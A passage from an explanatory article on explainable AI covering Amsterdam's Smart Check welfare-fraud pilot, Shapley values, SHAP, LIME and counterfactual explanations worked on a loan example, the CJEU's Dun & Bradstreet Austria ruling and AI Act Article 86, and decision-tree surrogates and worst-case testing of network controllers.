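The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others that advised the city. In late 2021, city staff presented the project to the council, including the features and the bias analysis. In March 2022, the council called for the project to stop.

The council objected to features such as year of birth, arguing that it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also said that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens without democratic control. The developers removed age and reduced the number of features, which met part of the first objection. To object to the features, the council needed to know what they were, and the city could have listed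 them for an opaque model too.

Changing the curves could not have answered the other two objections. The city's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have approved Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. That may be true, but it doesn't answer their point about proportion. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

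*The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues for judging the system by counting its good and bad outcomes and comparing the total with that of the existing procedure. This would at least have required the city to examine its caseworkers as closely as its model. The city would still have had to decide how many prevented debts justify one needless home visit, and the pilot's results were too uncertain to show whether the model or the caseworkers did better.

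When the pilot stopped, the decision went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that their selections were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, because many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to the caseworkers too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

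## Credit scores: feature attributions and what a court required

Anyone inspecting Amsterdam's Smart Check could read off each feature's contribution to a score. A lender can't do this if its model is a neural network or combines hundreds of decision trees. It can still produce a feature attribution, which is a number for each input that shows how much it contributed to one output, but it has to calculate those numbers afterwards by running the model on altered data.

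### Sharing out the lost points

Suppose a lender's neural network scores applicants exactly as this formula would, although nobody at the lender knows the formula:

$$\text{score} = 60 + \text{income} - \text{debt} \times (1 + \text{missed payments})$$

Income and debt are scored in thousands of euros, and the lender approves scores of 75 or more. Dora earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 60 + 30 − 12 × 2 = 66, so the lender refuses her. A typical applicant earns €40,000, owes €4,000, has missed no payments and scores 96. Dora wants to know why her score is 30 points lower.

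The lender could start with the typical applicant's data and swap in Dora's one item at a time. If it swaps the debt first, the score falls 8 points, from 96 to 88. If it swaps the missed payment first and then the debt, the debt lowers the score by 16 points, from 92 to 76, because a missed payment doubles the weight of debt. Neither order is more correct.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had solved a similar problem in 1953, when he asked how people who earn something together should divide it. His answer was to average each person's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Three inputs can come in six orders:

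| Order of swapping | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | −10 | −8 | −12 |
| Income, missed payment, debt | −10 | −16 | −4 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | −10 | −8 | −12 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | −10 | −8 | −12 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | −10 | −16 | −4 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | −10 | −16 | −4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−10** | **−12** | **−8** |

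The general formula groups together orders that give the same result. For input i out of a set N of n inputs, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where S is a set of inputs already swapped, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score at that point. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For Dora's debt, it is 1/3 when nothing comes before it, 1/6 when only income does, 1/6 when only the missed payment does, and 1/3 when both do:

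$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-16) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-16) = -12$$

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an input that never changes the score gets zero, two inputs with identical effects get equal shares, and the shares for the sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares. These conditions are reasonable for dividing a total fairly, but Dora may want something else, such as advice on what to change. Without the missed payment, she would score 78 and the lender would approve her. She could easily misread the −8 as the number of points she would regain, which would bring her to only 74, still a refusal.

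### SHAP and LIME

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. Three inputs make only 8 combinations of swapped and unswapped data, but 30 inputs make more than a billion. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, estimates the values instead. Its general-purpose version runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits the attributions to the results by weighted regression. (For models built from decision trees, a faster version can calculate them exactly.)

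The simplest way to estimate a Shapley value is to average over a few random orders, but a small sample can mislead. A program that drew only the first and third rows of the table would give the debt −8 and the missed payment −12, the reverse of the right answer. More samples make such errors smaller but require more runs of the model.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of Dora's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, counting the copies closest to Dora's data most heavily. This weighted sum is called a surrogate model, and its weights are the explanation. For Dora, the weights would be about +1 point for each extra thousand of income, −2 for each extra thousand of debt, and −12 for each extra missed payment.

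LIME's numbers are the rates at which the score changes with each input near Dora's values, whereas SHAP's are each input's share of the gap between her score and someone else's. Both are therefore right about income, which gets a positive number from LIME because earning more would raise Dora's score, and a negative one from SHAP because she earns less than the typical applicant. LIME's ranking also depends on the units, unless the program rescales the inputs first. If debt is measured in thousands of euros, its weight is much smaller than that of a missed payment, but in tens of thousands its weight is −20 and it ranks first.

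### Choosing the comparison

The typical applicant is a baseline, the reference case that an attribution compares someone with. The lender could reasonably choose another one. Dora is asking why she was refused and not approved, so it might compare her with someone who only just passes, say a person who earns 25,000, owes 10,000 and has missed no payments. That person scores exactly 75. The same averaging over six orders then gives different results:

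| Input | Compared with a typical applicant | Compared with one who just passes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +5 |
| Debt | −12 | −3 |
| Missed payment | −8 | −11 |
| **Total** | **−30** | **−9** |

The applicant, the model and the method are the same, but Dora's income goes from the second-largest reason against her to a point in her favour, and the missed payment goes from the smallest reason to the largest. A lender that reported only the biggest factor would mention debt in one letter and the missed payment in the other. Lenders can choose the comparison group, because the official commentary on American credit rules accepts either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

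SHAP normally averages over many people's records instead of using one baseline, so the lender has to choose whose records to use. The lender also has to decide how to fill in the inputs that the program hasn't swapped yet. In the table, those inputs keep the baseline's values whatever Dora earns. But if people who earn 30,000 usually owe 8,000, one could argue that once the program has swapped in Dora's income, it should assume a debt of 8,000 until it swaps in hers. The score would then fall from 96 to 82 at the first step instead of to 86, and part of debt's effect would be attributed to income. Under this second approach, an input that the model ignores can still receive a share because it tends to go with one that the model uses.

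### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation avoids the baseline. It describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision, and Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the case for it in 2017. The lender could tell Dora that it would have approved her if:

- she had earned 39,000,
- she had owed 7,500,
- she had missed no payments, or
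- she had earned 35,000 and owed 10,000.

Changing the missed payment would have brought her score to 78, and the other three changes would have brought it to exactly 75. To find such changes, a program tries altered versions of Dora's data and looks for the nearest one that the model approves. Somebody has to define "nearest" by deciding whether 9,000 more in income is a bigger change than 4,500 less in debt. The search should also be limited to changes that are possible. Dora can't undo a missed payment, though the record of it may eventually expire.

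Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering an income of 39,000 and reading the score. The counterfactual is therefore verifiably faithful, but only to the model's behaviour at one other point, and it doesn't guarantee a score next year. If Dora reaches an income of 39,000 but has missed a second payment by then, she will score 63. None of the four statements mentions that missed payments increase the weight of her debts, which is perhaps the most useful thing she could learn about this model.

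### Testing attributions against the model

Dora's Shapley values add up to the 30 points between her and the typical applicant. This is a weak test of faithfulness, since any three numbers with the same total would pass it. Changing the inputs one at a time is more informative. If the lender replaces Dora's debt with the typical applicant's, her score rises by 16. Replacing the missed payment adds 12, and replacing the income adds 10. Debt comes first by this test too, but the missed payment moves ahead of income.

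The two rankings differ because this test starts from Dora's own data and changes one input at a time, whereas a Shapley value also averages in changes made while other inputs still had the typical applicant's values. A Shapley value can therefore be correct as an average but still poorly predict what one change would do. Developers can also make a biased model produce attributions that don't reveal its bias.

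Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva made a more basic objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from sets of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever the other inputs are. Such a set is irreducible if no input can be dropped from it without losing that guarantee. An input is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set; otherwise it is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that an irrelevant input can have a nonzero Shapley value and can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant input can have a value of zero.

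A contrived grading model with two yes-or-no inputs is enough to show this:

| | Rents | Owns a home |
|---|---|---|
| Has defaulted before | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |
| Has never defaulted | Grade 0 | Grade 4 |

A renter who has defaulted gets grade 1. The default settles the grade by itself, so it is relevant and renting is irrelevant. The Shapley values here depend on the average grade of everyone who matches the facts known so far. With nothing known, the average over the four cells is 1.5. Learning of the default first lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, while learning of it after the renting raises the average from 0.5 to 1. These changes of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel, so the default's Shapley value is zero. Renting changes the average by −1 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its value is −0.5. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to renting, even though the default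 alone decided the grade.

This renter would learn from the Shapley attribution that renting lowered their result by half a grade, but would get exactly the same grade after buying a house. A defender of Shapley values could fairly reply that they measure how the average result moves as facts come in, while relevance concerns what guarantees a result, but that distinction doesn't help the renter.

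*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones even when the model outputs only yes or no. The problem therefore can't be blamed solely on treating grades as numbers, though an average of grade 0 and grade 4 may mean nothing. The proofs show that a high Shapley value doesn't guarantee relevance, but not that most high values are misleading. The paper leaves the distribution of such cases to further research, and doesn't establish how often they occur in models that lenders actually use.

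Huang and Marques-Silva later changed their diagnosis. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), written with Olivier Létoffé, traces the fault to the quantity being averaged and not to Shapley's formula. For example, one can give a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the grading model, the default then gets an attribution of 1 and renting gets 0. Under this definition, an irrelevant input always gets zero, because adding it never turns a set that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. However, the attributions no longer add up to a difference in scores, which many SHAP users wanted to explain.

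SHAP's estimates may also be inaccurate. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) mentions experiments that suggested little or no correlation between them and exact Shapley values. The two calculations may have filled in missing inputs differently, so this result doesn't prove that SHAP's sampling is bad. But it does mean that a lender can't defend a SHAP chart merely by citing Shapley's four conditions.

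### When methods disagree

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six attribution methods on four datasets, including one on German borrowers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of these methods, reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people commonly treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Dora's two rankings above, which swap second and third place, have a correlation of 0.5.

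Work from 2026 has mostly tried to explain the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of it is expected, because the methods calculate different quantities, as SHAP and LIME do for Dora. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use inputs at the same level of detail, and share a baseline. A method is unstable if its ranking changes between runs with the same settings, but two methods with different settings can produce different rankings without either being faulty. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of desirable ones, so a better method won't remove the need to choose.

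A single method's settings matter too, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of flood detection from satellite radar images. It cites earlier researchers who recommend choosing a baseline that suits the explanation's purpose. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing inputs and divide joint effects among inputs, then looks for groups of cases on which the methods agree. In the loan formula, people with no missed payments can form such a group. Their score is 60 plus income minus debt. If the baseline also has no missed payments, swapping an input has the same effect in every order, so Shapley values match the results of changing one input at a time.

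A lender's choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of these pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 per cent the two lists shared no features. For 200 people in a census dataset, a logistic regression and a model built from decision trees gave identical predictions, but their top three features differed for 99.5 per cent of them. If one list includes sex and the other doesn't, an auditor would flag one model and pass the other.

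A faithful explanation should reflect how each model works, so this kind of disagreement isn't a defect in the attributions. But it limits what a refused applicant can conclude. "You were refused because of your debts" describes the model this lender trained, and another lender with an equally accurate model might refuse the same person for other reasons.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

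An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments, had produced it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to provide this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

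The company had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment had led the operator to believe the opposite. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had not explained enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although the company had disclosed nothing more. CK then challenged the council's decision in court.

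That court, the Administrative Court in Vienna, appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert said the company should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

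### What the Court held

The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The duty to explain therefore fell on the scoring company, even though the operator had refused the contract.

CK has a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The company can't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be intelligible enough. It also can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complicated to explain. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the test is whether she can understand which of her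 data the company used and how.

The Court based these requirements on people's rights under the GDPR to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term or prescribe a method.

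The Court also addressed the contradiction between the two assessments. If the score CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, the company must explain how it obtained the latter. In that case, an account of the "equal weighting" would be intelligible but would describe the wrong calculation.

The Court held that a company can't withhold everything by invoking a trade secret, and that an Austrian law that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. But the customer isn't automatically entitled to see the secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the expert's list of scores. The Court left the Vienna court to apply these rules to CK's case.

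### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be a high-risk one listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

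Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still gives that date. But in July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86. According to a Council of the EU document on the proposal, no system is classified under those rules until they apply. By that reasoning, Article 86 would be in force with nothing to apply to. A lawyer might argue that a system "listed in Annex III" is on the list whatever the date, but a refused borrower would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

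Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a bank's existing scoring model has no such deadline.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 should let people challenge decisions effectively, much as the Court required under the GDPR. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more doubtful, predicting that the older GDPR right will limit the new one's effect. This seems right for fully automated credit scores, since the GDPR already gives CK more than Article 86 would add. Article 86 could matter more to someone whose loan officer considered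 a score but made the decision personally.

### Which explanations would meet the standard

A table of Dora's Shapley values would probably not be enough on its own. It shows which data the lender used, but she can't interpret "debt: −12" without knowing whom the lender compared her with. The network did not use this comparison to score her. The lender added it afterwards, and a different choice would have made her income an advantage instead of a disadvantage. A lender that used Shapley values would at least have to state the comparison in plain words and justify it.

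LIME has a worse problem, because its weights are those of a surrogate model. If the surrogate fits the original model badly near Dora's data, the letter will describe principles that the lender never applied. The lender could reduce this risk by measuring the fit and checking the claims against the original model, but then it might as well report what the original model did.

Counterfactuals come closest to what the Court suggested, and the lender can verify each one before sending it. But if Dora learned only that an income of 39,000 would have been enough, she wouldn't know that the lender had used her missed payment, and she couldn't object if the record of it was wrong. In a better letter, about half a page long, the lender would list the three inputs and their values, and explain that it adds points for income, subtracts points for debt, and subtracts more for debt when there are missed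 payments. It would also give her score, the pass mark, and two or three changes that would have raised her score enough to pass. The formula itself might work as well for a customer comfortable with arithmetic, since the Court objected to complex formulas and this one is short.

If a model used hundreds of inputs, the lender would have to group them and leave some details out, and a list of counterfactuals might miss an important interaction between inputs. A model designed to be readable would be easier to describe accurately, but Amsterdam's experience shows that such a model can still treat groups unfairly.

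Such a letter is evidence that the lender refused Dora because of these data and would have approved her with certain other data. She can use it to dispute a debt she has already paid, or to argue that one missed payment shouldn't count for so much. The letter provides no evidence that people who score 66 fail to repay more often than people who score 75, or that the score treats groups equally.

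Dora also can't tell whether the letter is true. CK noticed a problem only because a favourable score didn't fit a refusal, and a more careful company could have sent her a false explanation that agreed with its decision. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to make it possible to check for this. Under the judgment, CK may never see that list, but an authority or a court can demand it and compare the company's explanation with the calculation it ran.

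## Neural network controllers rewritten as decision trees

The surrogate model that LIME fits for Dora describes the lender's network only for applicants much like her. Someone who runs a data centre or a video service usually wants to know how a network behaves in general, so several research teams have fitted surrogates, mostly decision trees, to whole networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, where each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

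Many of these networks allocate resources. Pensieve, published in 2017, chooses the quality of streamed video. For each four-second chunk, it picks one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps), based mainly on recent download speeds and how much video the player has stored up. Other networks choose which job a computing cluster runs next. *Learning-based Two-tiered Online Optimization of Region-wide Datacenter Resource Allocation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that decides how many servers each of a company's business units gets. A constraint solver then picks the individual machines.

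Engineers wrote the rules of the Perseverance rover's scheduler by hand, whereas these networks learn by reinforcement learning. The network tries out decisions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its weights to increase a score called the reward. For each chunk of video, Pensieve's reward is

$$\frac{b_t}{1000} - 4.3\,r_t - \frac{|b_t - b_{t-1}|}{1000}$$

where b_t is the chunk's bitrate in kbps and r_t is the number of seconds for which the picture freezes. A one-second freeze costs as much as a chunk of the best quality earns, and changing the bitrate also costs something.

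Before handing over control, an operator needs to know which inputs lead to which outputs and how badly the controller could fail. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that operators want the first so that they can find faults and make adjustments, and have little use for an account of individual neurons. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) have the operator ask whether there are realistic conditions in which the controller does far worse than it could, how much it would lose, and whether anyone can prevent this without spoiling its ordinary performance. Decision trees are much better at showing which inputs lead to which outputs than at answering these questions about failure.

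### Extracting a tree

The methods differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the network and record its inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a tree to the records. A program looks for the question that best separates the network's different outputs, splits the records by the answer, and does the same with each part.
3. Run the tree, and wherever it makes a mistake or meets an unfamiliar situation, record what the network would have done.
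4. Add these corrections to the records, fit a new tree, and repeat.
5. Prune the tree by removing the branches that matter least.

The corrections matter because a controller's decisions affect what it sees next. If a tree chooses slightly too high a bitrate several times in a row, the player's video buffer runs down to a level that Pensieve's choices would never have produced. The first set of records contains no such situation, so the tree's next choice is little better than a guess. Li, Lan and Papka (2024), in *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, found that a tree fitted once did not imitate their job scheduler well, and they repeated the cycle five times.

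Not every record deserves equal weight. A bad bitrate choice does little harm when the player has plenty of video stored, but can freeze the picture when it has almost none. Meng and colleagues therefore pick records for fitting with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s,a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. The difference is large when the worst available action would be costly. Li and colleagues use a simpler filter and discard every record with three or fewer jobs waiting, because the choice hardly matters then. This made their trees up to 34 per cent smaller on one supercomputer's workload and up to 48 per cent smaller on another's.

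*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that works on any model that returns an output for a given input. With its suggested settings, Trustee fits 50 trees, each to a random 30 per cent of the data, and picks the one that best imitates the model. It cuts that tree down to the ten branches that cover the most cases. It repeats this process ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the other nine. This last step guards against returning an unusual tree by chance. When the researchers left it out and ran the tool 50 times on one model, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80 per cent of the time.

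### What 95 per cent fidelity leaves out

Suppose a tree has 95 per cent fidelity to Pensieve, so that the two agree on 950,000 of a million decisions. The fidelity figure doesn't show when the other 50,000 occur. Suppose the viewer's connection has just collapsed in 10,000 of the million cases. The tree could disagree with Pensieve in all of those cases and still have 95 per cent fidelity if it agreed in 96 per cent of the others. It would then explain nothing about what Pensieve does at the moments an operator worries about most.

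The fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If the network chose the same bitrate 90 per cent of the time, a tree that always gave that bitrate would have 90 per cent fidelity. A tree with 95 per cent fidelity would therefore account for only half of the remaining decisions.

An operator can measure fidelity separately for collapsed connections if the records contain enough of them. No fidelity figure covers conditions that never occurred in the records. Figures from different papers may not be comparable because they use different measures. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues use the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. For numerical outputs, they use R-squared, which measures how closely two sets of numbers match. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often a tree made the same choice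 as Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs. The tree matched Decima in 94.3 per cent of choices between two tasks, while random choices would have matched half the time.

### Shortcuts in published classifiers

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published uses of machine learning, most of them for classifying network traffic. They chose work with public code and data so they could reproduce it first.

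| Task | Model | Fidelity | Problem inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | Neural network | 1.00 | Shortcut |
| Detecting Heartbleed attacks | Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.99 | Fails on unfamiliar examples |
| Detecting malicious traffic | nPrintML | 0.99 | Relies on accidental patterns |
| Detecting Mirai attacks | Kitsune (several neural networks) | 0.99 | Fails on unfamiliar examples |
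| Identifying operating systems | nPrintML | 0.99 | May fail on unfamiliar examples |
| Identifying internet-connected devices | Iisy | 0.99 | Probably a shortcut |
| Choosing video bitrates | Pensieve | 0.99 | May fail on unfamiliar examples |

Trees with high fidelity were not always readable. The Heartbleed detector's tree had 899 nodes, far too many to follow, until the researchers cut it to its top three branches. Cutting Kitsune's tree to three branches lowered its fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94.

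A VPN, or virtual private network, carries traffic inside an encrypted connection. The VPN classifier was meant to recognise such traffic from the first 784 bytes of a recorded session, and its developers had reported almost perfect results. The decision tree for this classifier had only three conditions, each on a single byte, and its output matched the network's on every test case.

To find out why three bytes were enough, the researchers checked what those bytes contained. The ordinary recordings all began with an Ethernet header, which is a label for delivering data within a local network, but about 90 per cent of the VPN recordings lacked one, so the same position usually held different things in the two kinds of file. Byte 49 was usually a protocol number in the VPN files, either 6 or 17. In the ordinary files it was part of a machine's hardware address, which is usually a larger number.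 The tree's first test, whether byte 49 was 17 or less, separated nearly all the files by this difference in format, which has nothing to do with VPNs. Another test handled ordinary traffic from two machines whose addresses had low numbers in that position.

The researchers then tested the explanation on the network. They altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic, which would have made the tree misclassify every recording. The network's F1 score stayed at 0.955 because the network also used other shortcuts. The tree did not include these because the three bytes always gave the same answer. The network's score fell to 0.398, about the level of random guessing, only when the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes.

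The tree had perfect fidelity but misidentified which bytes the network needed. It still led the researchers to the right part of the file, and the second test, on the network itself, proved the flaw. Without that test, the developers might have corrected three bytes and believed they had fixed the classifier.

Two other cases were similar. In the data behind the malicious-traffic detector, attacks came from outside the local network and harmless traffic came from inside, so a counter that changes as data passes from one network to the next was almost enough to tell them apart. The detector scored 0.999 on that data but averaged 0.282 on traffic from a university campus. The Heartbleed detector had learned from examples that all followed one pattern. It missed all 1,000 new examples in which the researchers varied that pattern realistically.

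Jacobs and colleagues say that one confirmed shortcut proves a model can't be trusted to work as intended, but that failing to find one doesn't prove it can. They also warn that a handful of reproducible models can't represent the whole field. Trustee doesn't recognise a shortcut by itself, so someone who knew what a protocol number looks like had to read the tree.

### What trees revealed about resource controllers

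Meng and colleagues' tree for Pensieve first tests the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing hand-written methods did not put first. When they redesigned the network to feed this input directly into its last layer, the average quality score rose by 5.1 per cent. This supports the tree as an explanation of the network, although the new design may simply have been easier to train.

They also noticed that Pensieve rarely chose two of its middle bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. On a steady 3,000 kbps link, which can carry about 2,850 kbps of video, the best policy is to choose 2,850 every time. Pensieve chose it 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. A mixture of those two that averages 2,850 gets the same score for picture quality as 2,850 every time, but the reward formula subtracts 2.45 for each switch, nearly as much as it adds for a chunk at 2,850.

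The tree copied this behaviour, which can also be found by simply counting Pensieve's choices. The tree was more useful for the repair. Retraining the network could have taken days and might not have worked. Instead, the researchers duplicated the records with the neglected bitrates until each bitrate made up about 1 per cent of the data, then fitted a new tree, which takes less than 40 seconds. On one set of mobile connections, the new tree beat the original network by about 1 per cent on average. Because it improved on Pensieve by making different choices, it is a less faithful explanation of Pensieve.

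Li and colleagues used trees to find out why a reward had failed. Their network was meant to reduce average slowdown, where a job's slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by its running time. One candidate reward seemed to match this goal because it penalised the current slowdown of every job in the system. But decisions in the resulting tree depended mainly on how long each job had already waited, and the network behaved much like a first-come, first-served queue.

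Running the job with the worst slowdown first can make the average slowdown worse. Suppose a machine runs one job at a time. A two-hour job has been waiting for ten hours, and a one-hour job has just arrived. If the older job goes first, the slowdowns are 6 and 3. If the newer job goes first, they are 6.5 and 1, which is a better average. The reward trained the network to remove the job with the worst slowdown so far, when the choice should have depended on how much waiting each option would cause. When the reward was based only on running times, the tree mainly tested job length and favoured short jobs, and average waiting time and slowdown fell by up to 66 per cent. The tree showed what the network had learned from the first reward, whereas performance figures alone would have shown only that this reward was worse.

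### Testing the controller directly

Hè and colleagues object that surrogate trees lose fidelity in rare conditions, where the worst failures occur. Their program, ReGuard, searches for those conditions by running the controller itself. It looks for a sequence of network conditions e with the largest regret,

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

where J is the total reward, π is the controller, and π′ ranges over a set of reference methods, mostly simple established ones. If the connection fails completely, every method does badly and the regret is small. A large regret means that the controller failed where a known method succeeded.

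ReGuard found conditions in which three controllers, including Pensieve, lost between 43 and 64 per cent of the achievable performance. Another of the three, Park, distributes jobs among fast and slow servers. On ordinary workloads, it sent 5.6 per cent of jobs to one slow server. On the workloads ReGuard found, it sent 76.3 per cent to that server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of the decisions. A tree fitted to ordinary workloads would have had few examples of this behaviour to learn from, and pruning might have removed any branches based on them.

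This is stronger evidence of a flaw than a branch in a surrogate, because anyone can replay the workload and watch the real controller fail. But it doesn't rule out worse failures. Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is within ε + δ of the true maximum, where ε is how far the search falls short of the best it could find and δ is how far the reference methods fall short of the best possible policy in their class. They don't claim that their search always achieves a small ε, so an operator can't use the result as a firm upper limit on losses.

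ReGuard also writes short rules that correct the controller in risky situations. One of Park's rules flags a small job when the slow server has a backlog and a certain fast server has room. In the first round, such rules closed 79 to 85 per cent of the gaps and slightly improved performance on ordinary workloads.

An operator can have a proof for some claims. In *C3* (renamed Canopy in 2026), Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) train a network that controls how much data a computer sends before waiting for acknowledgement. An established hand-written method calculates an amount, and the network multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. They want the network to satisfy properties such as never increasing the amount after a long delay in the queue.

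To check a property, a verifier puts ranges of inputs through the network instead of single numbers. If one step computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 3 and y between 0 and 2, the result must lie between 0 and 6. The verifier does this for every layer to obtain a range that must contain every possible output, though it may be wider than necessary. If the property allows outputs from −1 to 0 and the computed range is −0.4 to −0.1, the property holds for every input in the input ranges, including inputs nobody has recorded. If the computed range is −0.4 to 0.3, the proof fails because the range exceeds the upper limit by 0.3.

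Yang and colleagues feed that shortfall back into the reward, so training pushes the network towards behaviour the verifier can prove. Their network reduced the longest queueing delays (the 95th percentile) by up to 78 per cent compared with the network they started from, while using a similar share of the available bandwidth. The proofs cover large parts of the possible inputs, but not all of them.

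Such a proof is far better than a surrogate tree for a claim like "this controller never sends more when the queue is long", because even a tree with 99.9 per cent fidelity could miss a thousand exceptions in a million decisions. But the proof covers only the controller's decision. Whether users get fast connections also depends on how the network and the traffic affect each other over time, which Hè and colleagues consider impractical to verify. Someone must also think of the property before it can be proved. Nobody would have written a property about misaligned Ethernet headers, a problem that a tree revealed without anyone looking for it.

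### Running the tree in place of the network

An operator can also switch off the network and let the tree make the decisions. In tests on recorded traffic and workloads, this cost little performance and saved a great deal of computation:

| Network | Performance of the tree | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Within 0.6% of the network's | Adds 0.06 seconds to page loading instead of 9.36 |
| AuTO, which schedules data flows in a data centre | Within 2% | About 2.3 milliseconds per decision instead of 62 |
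| Li and colleagues' job scheduler | Within 3% on one machine and 5% on another | 0.0003 seconds per decision instead of 0.02 |

The tree's speed can improve the allocation. Short data flows finish before AuTO's neural network has decided what to do with them, so the tree could manage 33 per cent more flows.

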